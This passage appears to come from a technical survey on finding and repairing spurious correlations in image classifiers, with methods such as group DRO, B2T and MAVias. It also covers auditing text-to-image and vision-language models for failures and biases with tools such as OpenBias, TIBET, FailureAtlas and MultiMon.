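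SAIA and the MAIA-style agent differed most clearly on ten models with two planted attributes. When a model responded only when both were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA identified both attributes in four of five cases and the MAIA-style agent in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA identified both in only one of five. For a detector that responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that it responded to traditional park benches in natural settings.

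*UNBOX* takes the agent approach furthest, using no photographs and only the classifier's output probabilities. It generates an image from a prompt and compares the classifier's probability for the chosen class with a running average of earlier probabilities. One language model uses the trend to suggest changes, and another rewrites the prompt. Whenever a prompt scores well, UNBOX also generates an image from each of its main words alone to find out which ones raise the probability.

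To find spurious attributes, UNBOX has a vision-language model describe the high-scoring images and counts the descriptions. On Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which are the cues themselves rather than their opposites. But UNBOX searches for anything that raises the class probability, including real features, so its results for dog sleds could include the sled as well as the snow. A name from UNBOX is therefore only a candidate for a paired test. The search can also be slow, taking up to 1,000 steps per class at about 15 seconds each on two H100 graphics processors.

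### What can spoil the test

An edit may change more than its instruction asks for. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made the person muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. If accuracy fell after such an edit, nobody could tell which change was responsible. People should compare a sample of original and edited images side by side and note every difference. The control edit should also cover an area of similar size to the edit being tested, since a small change to the sky would be a poor control for snow across the whole ground.

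Sometimes the generator draws the wrong object, and the classifier is right to reject it. When Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated images, 3.95% did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects. The second figure is close to the 1.73% rate for crayfish in nets, and harder prompts produce more mistakes. One prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker. In LANCE, people judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. The other 5% could account for a large part of the accuracy drops, which were only 4 to 8 points.

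The best way to check that the generated images show the intended class is for a person to look at them without knowing the predictions and discard those that don't. Metzen and colleagues used a second classifier instead. A VGG16 network classified 25% of the images of orange minivans as snowploughs and a ConvNeXt only 1%, which suggests that most of the images did show minivans. Comparing classifiers can't detect an object that misleads both of them.

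Vendrow and colleagues filtered images automatically with CLIP, which kept 80% of the images set in grass and 63% of those set on a beach. A filter like this may also throw out correctly drawn objects that are hard to recognise. If CLIP and the classifier fail on the same images, filtering will hide some of the errors the test is meant to find.

A classifier may also fail on generated images, whatever they show, because they are unlike anything in its training set. Regenerating photographs without an edit tests for this, and a control edit is a stricter test. Generated images can instead be easier to classify than real photographs. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 8% of ImageNet's fly photographs but on only 0.48% of generated flies, probably because the generator produces typical, clear examples. Error rates on generated images are therefore poor estimates of error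 rates in use, even when the difference in error rate between two prompts is real.

Finally, the generator may have learned the same correlation as the classifier. The generator that Li and colleagues used almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. Such pictures can't reveal that a tie detector depends on the wearer being a man. In an experiment, the researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in different proportions. SAIA found the dependency in every version, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men.

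To avoid this problem, the prompts should state both values of the attribute ("a man wearing a tie", "a woman wearing a tie"), and someone should count how many of the images match the prompts. If the generator doesn't produce the unusual combination, editing a real photograph may work. SAIA sometimes switched to editing when its prompts failed.

### Agreement with real photographs

Real photographs have mostly supported the direction of the effects, but the samples are small. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs for each of four Google searches. Adding "on flower" to the search query raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish classified as fences from zero to four. Neither difference would be statistically significant by itself.

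They also tested for 36 other errors, with about 100 photographs per search. Thirty of these never occurred, with or without the added description, so those photographs neither confirmed nor contradicted the generated results. Among the other six, the largest reported increase was for robins, which five ResNet-50 networks labelled as hummingbirds an average of 1.1% of the time in photographs from the plain search and 10.3% of the time in photographs of robins in flight.

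Metzen and colleagues found 16 suitable photographs of orange minivans, and the classifiers each labelled six to eight of them as snowploughs, so the confusion is evidently not limited to images from Stable Diffusion. But ConvNeXt made this mistake on only 1% of the generated images and on six of the 16 photographs, so the generated images were misleading about which classifier was safe from it.

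Li and colleagues compared scores with and without the named attribute for three concepts in CLIP and two in YOLOv8, an object detector. The table shows how much higher the average score was with the attribute:

| Model and concept | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.03 | 0.15 |
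| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The effects had the same direction on real and generated images in all five cases, but they were smaller on real images for CLIP and larger for YOLOv8. The real images were not pairs, so confounders may explain some of this difference. For pedestrians, for example, the attribute was a crossing, and people on crossings may also be closer to the camera.

A user who can get the object can avoid both the generator and the confounders by photographing it. Vendrow and colleagues photographed a plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, to confirm that the missing food caused the errors.

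## Using a name to relabel groups and retrain or prompt a model

Once a name has passed an intervention test, a developer can use it to repair the classifier. The most direct repair is to collect more of the missing pictures, such as waterbirds in forests, but this can be slow and expensive. The developer can instead sort the existing training pictures by the named attribute and train a new model to do well on the rare combinations of class and attribute.

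### From a keyword to a group for every image

Kim and colleagues use CLIP to sort training images into groups. For CelebA, they write one set of prompts with "man" or "male" and another with no group name, such as "a photo of a celebrity". For Waterbirds, they use the "land" and "water" headings from their comparison with Domino, keep only keywords with scores above 1.0, and write prompts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". CLIP gives each image the label of the closest prompts. That label and the image's class together determine which of four groups the image belongs to.

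Small groups are sensitive to CLIP's mistakes. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. If CLIP mislabelled the background in 5% of each group, the group labelled "land" would contain about 53 pictures with water and 53 with land, so about half of it would be wrong.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reduces this problem by giving each image a probability of belonging to each group, so an ambiguous image counts partly towards each group it might belong to. It reports worst-group accuracies of 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, using probabilities from CLIP and no group annotations.

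### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, which the few waterbirds on land hardly affect. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. Sagawa and colleagues optimise this by giving each group a weight. The algorithm multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 1 (far larger than in practice) changes their weights to 0.27 and 0.73, so the next update mostly helps the second group.

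Group DRO does little for a network that fits its training set perfectly, because even the worst group then has a loss near zero. With standard settings, it scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every training image, and group DRO then reached 86.7%. The penalty did not help ordinary training, which scored 37.8% with it.

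A model's accuracy on small groups also tends to be lower on new images than on training images. Sagawa and colleagues account for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

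A simpler option is to sample every group equally often. In a separate comparison with more tuning, this gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO and 63.7% and 47.8% for ordinary training. Most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training therefore comes from having group labels.

### B2T's retraining results

Kim and colleagues ran group DRO on the groups from their keywords and compared it with methods that need no names. One of these, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trains a model briefly, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra copies of them. Another, Correct-n-Contrast, also infers the groups without annotations. These are the results from 2024, with the figures for both nameless methods taken from an earlier paper:

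| Training | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8 | 89.3 | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Group DRO, B2T keywords | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Group DRO, true labels | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

The keywords did as well as the true labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in the true labels may explain why the keywords did slightly better, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

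Better names would not have helped much on a harder task with cats and dogs, where the keywords included "street" for cats and "room" for dogs. When the rare combinations made up 12% of the data, worst-group accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, 74.5% with the keywords and 77.8% with the true labels. When they made up 1%, the figures were 37.5%, 51.6% and 52.6%, so even perfect labels did not make up for having so few pictures.

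Running B2T again on the repaired model shows which errors remain. "Man" disappeared from the keywords for blond faces, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. The score of "forest" for waterbirds fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. The score compares the remaining errors with the correct answers and doesn't measure how many errors are left, so this small drop doesn't mean the repair failed.

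Methods that train without group annotations still need group labels for validation. Kim and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and Liu and colleagues found that validation group labels were essential for tuning their method. Tuning by worst-group accuracy is easy with the official Waterbirds validation set because its backgrounds are evenly split. If it had the proportions of the training set, it would contain so few waterbirds on land that a single picture would change accuracy on that group by about seven points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repair methods on validation sets that kept the spurious correlation and found that the shortage of minority-group images made tuning unreliable.

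### Adding keywords to CLIP's prompts

CLIP can classify images without training on the task by comparing each image with a prompt for each class. Kim and colleagues added keywords to these prompts, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest". They used the same keywords for both classes, averaged the text embeddings for each class, and chose the class whose average was closest to the image's embedding.

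| Words added | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 76.2 |
| Names of the known groups | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| Keywords with negative scores | 45.4 | 72.9 |
| Keywords with positive scores | 61.7 | 80.0 |

This probably works because CLIP's embedding of "waterbird" already partly encodes a water background. Adding forests, beaches and lakes to the prompts for both classes makes their average embeddings more alike in background, so the prediction depends more on the bird.

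The gain depends on which words the user adds, not just on averaging over more prompts. Keywords with negative scores serve as a control, since they come from the same captions and go into the same kind of prompt, and they lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

However, these words aren't neutral. Adding "actress", which is close to the cue for blond faces, may strengthen the association between blond hair and women. A comparison with random words would show more clearly how much the good keywords help, and would be especially useful because the 2025 replication only partly confirmed the gain.

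### Training against many tags at once

A single keyword covers one attribute, but a picture may contain several that could mislead a classifier. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, ICCV 2025) handles them together, without forming groups:

1. The tagging model RAM lists what each training image shows, from a vocabulary of 4,585 tags.
2. GPT-4o discards the tags that help define the class, such as "beak" for a bird, and keeps the rest, such as "lake".
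3. A CLIP-style model turns the remaining tags into one embedding per image.
4. A small extra layer predicts the class from that embedding, and its class scores are added to those of the main network during training:

z = z_main + z_tag

After training, the developer throws the extra layer away and uses the main network alone.

Suppose the main network hasn't learned anything yet, and the tags for a waterbird on a lake give "waterbird" a lead of 3 over "landbird" in z_tag. The combined probability of "waterbird" is then 95%, so the main network gets a correction of 0.05. If the tags for a waterbird in a forest give "landbird" the same lead, the probability of "waterbird" is 5% and the correction is 0.95. The forest picture therefore influences the main network about 20 times as much as the lake picture, without anyone assigning it to a group.

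An extra loss term keeps the two sets of scores in proportion:

½ (‖z_main‖ − λ‖z_tag‖)²

The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and Sarridis and colleagues advise a smaller value when the bias is stronger. Without this term, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 89.4%. The best competing method without bias labels scored 88.7%.

The gain was larger on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars. Both the background and an object beside the car usually match the type of car, and only 10 of the 4,000 training pictures of city cars have both mismatched. When both were mismatched, accuracy fell by 6.7 points with MAVias and by 40.1 points with the best competing method.

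MAVias chooses its tags before training and doesn't check whether a classifier would rely on them. It also inherits GPT-4o's mistakes. Measured against tags that people sorted by hand, GPT-4o had 96.1% precision and 79.0% recall on Waterbirds, and 81.8% precision and 75.0% recall on CelebA.

### Does a successful repair confirm the name?

Retraining on "forest" can fix a classifier even if forests did not cause its errors, because an attribute that picks out nearly the same pictures as the true cause can work almost as well. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that they considered irrelevant, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender and 37.8% with ordinary training, so the substitute labels gave 84% of the improvement. A developer who had tried only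 the substitute labels would have seen a gain of 41 points and might have concluded that the classifier relied on lipstick.

Extra names can also be harmless. When Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man", worst-group accuracy hardly changed (90.0% against 90.4%). They didn't try "face" alone, which would have been a better test of a wrong name. Harmless extra names are convenient for repair, but we then can't tell from good results which names on a list mattered. Similarly, on Waterbirds, MAVias still reached 91.1% with only 30% of the tag vocabulary, and DISC's random concepts worked nearly as well as the chosen ones.

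Reweighting hard images can improve worst-group accuracy without naming the spurious attribute. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those for which the trained classifier changed its answer. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting, yet sampling flagged and unflagged images equally often within each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for sampling the true groups equally. This was a single run on one dataset, but Just Train Twice supports this finding on four tasks, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

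B2T should therefore be compared with the best method that doesn't use names, rather than with ordinary training. Its lead over Correct-n-Contrast was 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.6 on CelebA, and some of that may come from the training method instead of the keywords. A fairer test would form groups of the same sizes from the errors alone and also train on them with group DRO. The developer could also repeat the intervention test on the repaired model. If adding a forest used to make the model fail, it should now do so much less often, and the drop in failures should be larger than for a model repaired without the name.

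Waterbirds and CelebA can also make success look more complete than it is. Each has one well-known spurious attribute, and worst-group accuracy measures only reliance on that attribute. If a repaired bird classifier still relied on whether the bird was perching, this might not show in its score. The same limit applies to UNBOX's retraining result on Waterbirds.

### Repairing one shortcut and exposing another

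Naming every attribute soon produces too many groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) counts groups by multiplying the number of classes by the number of values of each attribute. By this formula, two classes and ten yes-or-no attributes would make 2,048 groups, or about two images per group in the Waterbirds training set.

Naming only some of a model's shortcuts carries a different risk, because removing only those can make the model misclassify images it used to get right. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear classifier that adds up the evidence from the real feature and from each shortcut. Suppose the shape of a city car counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object beside the car for 2.5, and each number is added if that feature points to the right answer and subtracted if it points to the wrong one. A city car with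 a country background and a city object scores 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, so the classifier gets it right. If retraining removes only the object's influence, the score drops to −1 and the classifier gets it wrong.

In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for particular groups. Removing every shortcut isn't always necessary. If only the background were removed, the object's contribution of 2.5 would still outweigh the car's shape, which contributes 2. But if the object contributed only 1.5, removing the background would be enough. Alavi found the predicted pattern in deep networks too.

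Alavi's method, PEEL, tests each candidate shortcut before using it for repair. One version captions images that are difficult for the classifier and images that it classifies confidently, and a language model turns the differences between the captions into proposed edits. PEEL keeps an edit if it changes the classifier's output more than a harmless edit of the same kind does, such as swapping one forest for another. It then retrains on edited images and looks for the next shortcut.

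On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, training with exact edits from a ready-made library beat methods that use group labels. Training with generated edits improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than training with exact ones. An edit that accidentally changes the bird while keeping its label can teach the model to ignore the bird, so someone has to check a sample of the edits.

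### When the attribute is sometimes relevant

Some named attributes are useful evidence even though they don't define the class. Real waterbirds, for example, spend much of their time on water, so a water background helps identify them. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when that feature adds no information to the real features.

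In an example of the kind they use, the right answer is y = 2a + 2b and the spurious feature is s = a + 1.5b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s learns 2a and ignores b. A model with s can fit the example with smaller weights by learning a + s, which equals 2a + 1.5b. When a and b are both 1, the right answer is 4, the model with s gives 3.5, and the model without it gives 2. If s were a − b instead, the model with s would give 1, so deleting s would reduce the error.

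Khani and Liang also found that removing hair colour from a classifier that detects lipstick made it more sensitive to earrings. To avoid the loss of accuracy from removing a spurious feature, they used a form of self-training on unlabelled data, which made the model robust to changes in that feature and kept average accuracy about the same.

It is often unclear whether a feature is relevant to a class. MAVias treated "fur" as irrelevant to carnivores and "swim" as irrelevant to fish. In tests on nine broad ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds from 85.1% to 89.6%, but lowered accuracy on objects against plain black from 93.1% to 91.9%. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model benefits from biases in the objects themselves, such as colour. Alternatively, MAVias may have suppressed some features that help to identify the animals.

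*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to classify each generated change to an image as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the change is irrelevant, such as altered eyebrows for a classifier that detects glasses, the image keeps its label. If the change is relevant, the vision-language model labels the image again. The method then briefly fine-tunes the classifier on both kinds of image.

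Group DRO is a milder repair than deletion because it lets the model use the background as long as it doesn't do badly on any group. Whether it improves overall accuracy depends on how common each group is where the classifier will be used. In Kumar's experiment, balancing the true groups lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water from 93.6% to 91.9% and raised it on waterbirds on land from 57.3% to 85.8%. At those rates, the repair reduces total errors on waterbirds if more than about 6% of them appear on land. For landbirds, the gain was smaller and the loss larger, so more than about 20% would have to appear on water. A developer might still accept more errors overall if mistakes on the rare group were more harmful.

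## Finding failures and biases in vision-language and text-to-image models

A classifier's answer can be checked against the label someone gave the picture, but models that generate images or text have no fixed label to match. A text-to-image model can draw many acceptable pictures of "a chef in a kitchen", and a vision-language model can describe one photograph correctly in many ways. Another model therefore usually judges each output, and the judging model's mistakes end up in the results.

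An image generator also accepts endless possible prompts, so an auditor has to choose which ones to test and learns nothing about the rest. When auditing a bird classifier, they can go through a fixed set of photographs.

These audits look for both failures and skews. A failure is an output that doesn't match the request, such as a red tomato for the prompt "a pink tomato". A skew is an imbalance across outputs that each match the request, such as when nearly all the pictures for "a chef" show men, so detecting one requires counting across many pictures.

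### Counting answers with OpenBias

*OpenBias* (2024) introduced a way to find skews without a ready-made list of suspects. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads a set of captions and proposes biases that pictures of them might show. For each bias, it writes a question and the possible answers, such as "What is the chef's gender?" with "man" and "woman". It drops a bias if the caption already settles the answer.
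2. The generator draws pictures from the same captions.
3. A question-answering model answers the question for each picture, and the program counts the answers.

The severity of a bias depends on the entropy of the answers:

severity = 1 + (Σ p log p) / log K

where p is the share of pictures with each answer and K is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 when all the answers are equally common and 1 when every picture gets the same one. These are the scores for 100 pictures of chefs:

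| Men | Women | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

The score rises slowly as imbalance first grows, so 0.28 may look mild even though it means four men for every woman. Small samples also inflate the score. With ten pictures per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.08 on average, because uneven splits that occur by chance count as skew.

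The language model in OpenBias proposes biases without seeing any images, so it can miss what the generator does. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts that expose biases, ran OpenBias on 200 of the prompts it had found. The proposal step ended with only 19 different biases. For a prompt about a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it suggested the kind of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the prompt specifies them. The comparison favours MineTheGap because its own search supplied the prompts.

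*AutoDebias* (2025) reports a larger gap, with its own method detecting biases at 91.6% accuracy and OpenBias at 31.1%. But its method had ten examples to work from, and its test included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to detect.

### Biases that depend on the prompt

Averaging over prompts can hide a skew. If 90% of the nurses a generator draws are women and 90% of the builders are men, the pooled pictures are evenly split and the severity is zero, although the severity for each prompt alone is 0.53.

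*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla et al., 2023) audits text-to-image models one prompt at a time. GPT-3 suggests biases that might be relevant to the prompt. For each one, it writes variants of the prompt that differ in that respect, such as "a male philosopher" and "a female philosopher". The text-to-image model generates 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each variant. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, then answers questions about the images, and *TIBET* counts the concepts in its answers.

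TIBET then compares the counts for the original prompt with those for each variant:

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

Here w and w′ are the counts of one concept in the two sets, and CAS stands for concept association score. Suppose gender is the only concept, and "a philosopher" gives 40 men and 8 women. If the male variant gives 48 men, its CAS is 40/(48 + 8), or 0.71. If the female variant gives 48 women, its CAS is 8/(40 + 48), or 0.09.

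The size of the bias is the average distance of these scores from their mean, divided by the largest value that average distance could have. For the philosophers this is 0.31/0.5, or 0.62. OpenBias would give the same pictures a severity of 0.35, so scores from the two tools aren't comparable.

In images of "a philosopher" generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, the largest biases were in culture, gender and facial expression, and most of the philosophers were Greek. Across 11 occupations, the average CAS with Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.56 for the male variant and 0.44 for the female variant. With version 2.1, the averages were 0.52 and 0.48.

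Chinchure and colleagues also asked people which biases might matter for each of 100 prompts. People agreed with 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of the biases that people picked. It had suggested 87% of the social biases they picked, such as gender and age. The true coverage may be lower, because people chose from ten options per prompt and couldn't add their own.

### Keywords and differences in generated pictures

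B2T starts from the generated images instead. A generator has no misclassified images, so Kim and colleagues captioned all the images Stable Diffusion generated for a prompt and extracted the common keywords. These included "woman" and "stethoscope" for the face of a nurse, "man" and "hardhat" for a construction worker, and "woman", "young" and "asian" for a maid.

To check a keyword, they used the generator itself. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by removing noise in steps, and at each step it calculates how to change the picture to fit the prompt better. The score of a keyword a for a prompt y is

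s(a; y) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖g(x; a) − g(x; y)‖

where D is the set of pictures x drawn for y, and g is the change that would make a picture fit the text better. If the pictures of nurses already show women, fitting them to "woman" requires much the same change as fitting them to "nurse", so the score is low.

This check doesn't depend on the captioner, although it only covers keywords taken from the captions. A low score could reflect either a bias or something the prompt asked for. For pictures of blond people, "blond" would pass as easily as "woman", so a person has to sort the keywords.

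VisDiff can compare two generators on the same prompts, so no one has to decide what the pictures should look like. A comparison of Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 used 1,634 prompts to propose differences and 10,000 others to test them. Version 2 produced more "vibrant and contrasting colors" and more pictures with frames or borders.

Measurements of saturation, which need no judge, confirmed the difference in colour. Saturation averaged 112.6 for version 2 and 110.5 for version 1 on the original prompts, and 98.0 and 93.5 on the new ones. These differences are small, at about 2% and 5%, so even a top-ranked difference may not matter to a user.

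### Searching a tree of objects and attributes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, looked for failures instead of skews. Their system, FailureAtlas, uses HiBug2's idea of testing combinations of attributes, but it can generate the images it needs instead of relying on a fixed dataset.

The search starts from 758 objects and 437 attributes taken from a language model and existing captions. It first tests each object alone, then adds one attribute, then two. For each prompt, the generator produces 25 images, and a vision-language model (Qwen2-VL-72B) answers multiple-choice questions about the object and its attributes. The prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

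Testing all 7.36 million combinations would take too long, so FailureAtlas prunes the tree. If "dog" fails, it skips "jumping dog" and every other extension. This assumes that adding attributes makes a prompt harder. Chen and colleagues point out that "a red strawberry" can be easier than "a strawberry", but they consider such cases rare. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, pruning left 4.2% of the two-attribute combinations. FailureAtlas also uses a small network to predict which prompts are likely to fail and tests those first, which roughly doubled the speed of finding failures.

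| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: tested | Failed (%) | SDXL Turbo: tested | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 21 | 758 | 12 |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 84 | 150,170 | 72 |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 44 | 889,487 | 37 |

The failure rate is lower with two attributes because pruning has already removed the objects and attributes that failed earlier. In total, the search found 247,430 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo has more error slices even though it is the better model, because it fails less often at the start and the search therefore tests many more of its combinations. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which generator to use, and the failure rates for single objects are more useful.

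SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter, and a round cake when asked for an oval one. Newer generators made similar errors in smaller case studies. SD3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, and FLUX.1-dev rarely drew a square camera when asked for one.

Chen and colleagues also compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a million samples from its training data. On average, the objects and attributes it drew badly were rarer in those samples. This fits the idea that the model had too few examples of them, but rare things may also be harder to draw. The model also drew some common objects badly, including badminton.

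The search required about 11 million images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. A user who needs only some of the failures can stop much earlier, since finding 10,000 error slices among prompts with two attributes took about 12,500 tests.

### Sentences that CLIP confuses

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) finds failures without generating any images. Many text-to-image models first convert the prompt into a CLIP embedding. If two sentences with different meanings have nearly the same embedding, the model will probably generate the same image for both, and that image will be wrong for at least one of them.

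The MultiMon system searches collections of captions for the 150 pairs that CLIP embeds most alike but that DistilRoBERTa, a separate language model, embeds differently. One such pair might be "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 generalises the pairs into descriptions, such as "CLIP ignores quantifiers", then writes new pairs to test each description.

GPT-4 produced 14 descriptions, including failures with negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had nearly identical CLIP embeddings. GPT-4 could have learned about these weaknesses in training, so Tong and colleagues also prompted it for failures without showing it the original pairs. It produced only two of the 14, and only 29.3% of the new pairs had similar embeddings.

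Two of the researchers then looked at pictures from four generators, without knowing where the prompts came from, and chose which sentence of the pair each picture matched. They found an error in 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% of pairs that GPT-4 wrote after reading randomly chosen captions. The generators are from 2022 and 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the method works with any model that embeds its prompts.

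MultiMon can miss confusions that CLIP shares with DistilRoBERTa. If both models give similar embeddings to "the dog the man chased" and "the dog that chased the man", MultiMon doesn't send the pair to GPT-4.

### Building slices by hand with VLSlice

For vision-language models such as CLIP, a user may want to know which pictures the model associates with a word. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, built an interactive tool for this that needs no labels. The user enters a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a second caption, such as "a photo of a CEO". The tool takes the 3,000 pictures that best fit the plain caption and scores each one by

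ΔC = Pᵃ − Pᵇ

where Pᵃ and Pᵇ are the picture's percentile ranks for the CEO caption and the plain caption. A picture at the 85th percentile for "CEO" and the 60th for "person" scores 0.25. The subtraction matters because a clear portrait tends to fit any caption about a person.

VLSlice groups similar pictures with similar scores, and the user collects groups into a slice, such as "men in suits". VLSlice then suggests more pictures of the same kind, as well as similar-looking pictures with opposite scores, which help the user notice that a slice is too narrow. For example, one group of people in glasses had positive scores, but the suggestions included women in glasses with negative scores, so glasses alone did not explain the positive scores.

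In a study with 22 people who knew machine learning, some used VLSlice and the others used a plain list sorted by ΔC. VLSlice users collected about 85 more pictures per task, and their slices were more coherent. When annotators tried to spot pictures that didn't belong, their F1 on the CEO task was 0.59 for VLSlice slices and 0.42 for list slices. On a task about "nice" houses, it was 0.46 for VLSlice and 0.20 for the list. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many slices they produced.

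People who had the plain list were also confident, but many named a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. This suggests that naming slices informally is risky.

CLIP selects the 3,000 pictures, so VLSlice can't reveal a bias against people whose pictures CLIP doesn't rank highly for "a person". Slyman and colleagues advise against using the tool to argue that a bias is absent.

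### Models that question other models

Newer systems train one model to find another's weaknesses. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, a questioner writes questions about an image, the model under test answers them, and a verifier checks both. The questioner learns from the reward

R = λ₁ (δ₁ + δ₂) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂ (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and C is 1 if the answer is correct, so only valid questions with wrong answers earn a positive reward. The δ terms reward variety. δ₁ is high if the question differs in meaning from earlier failures on the same image, and δ₂ is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions that began with the same words. After nine questions beginning "How many", a tenth gets a δ₂ of 0.1.

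Fine-tuning the questioner on questions from existing benchmarks makes its questions less varied, a problem that the variety terms in the reward address. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and answerer, 32.2% of the untrained questioner's valid questions were answered wrongly. Fine-tuning raised this to 37.0% but lowered the diversity score from 56 to 44. With the reward, the questions moved towards finer details and new combinations of skills during training.

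*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuditDM, a method that needs no verifier. It trains an auditor to write questions and generate images that make several models disagree. The auditor found more than 20 types of failure in Google's Gemma-3 and PaliGemma-2. Fine-tuning on the auditor's examples improved every model across 16 benchmarks, and a model with 3 billion parameters outperformed one with 28 billion.

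In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model tests a small one meant for phones and similar devices. The stronger model keeps a catalogue of weaknesses, each with a severity score and the questions that trigger it. The researchers started the catalogue with their own guesses, and over several rounds the system rewrote all of them and added failures they hadn't listed, including needless refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

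### How often the judge is wrong

Several of these projects compared the judge with people. The table shows how often they agreed.

| Judge or system | What it judged | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBias | Most common answer for a bias | 67 |
| MiniGPT-v2, in TIBET | Questions about generated pictures | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, in FailureAtlas | Objects | 96 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, in FailureAtlas | Attributes | 84 |
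| Gemini 3 Flash | Whether a question is valid | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whether an answer is wrong | 75 |

The last two rows come from the system with the trained questioner, and they matter a great deal for its results. If Gemini misjudged 25% of real failures and 25% of non-failures, a measured failure rate of 32.2% would mean a true rate of only about 14% ((0.322 − 0.25)/0.5). Some of the disagreement may be people's own mistakes, but most of the apparent failures could still be false alarms.

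FailureAtlas has a similar problem near its cutoff. If the judge wrongly rejected 16% of correct attributes, a generator that drew an attribute correctly in all 25 pictures would still score below 80% about a fifth of the time. The real rate of false alarms depends on how often the judge rejects correct attributes, which overall agreement doesn't measure.

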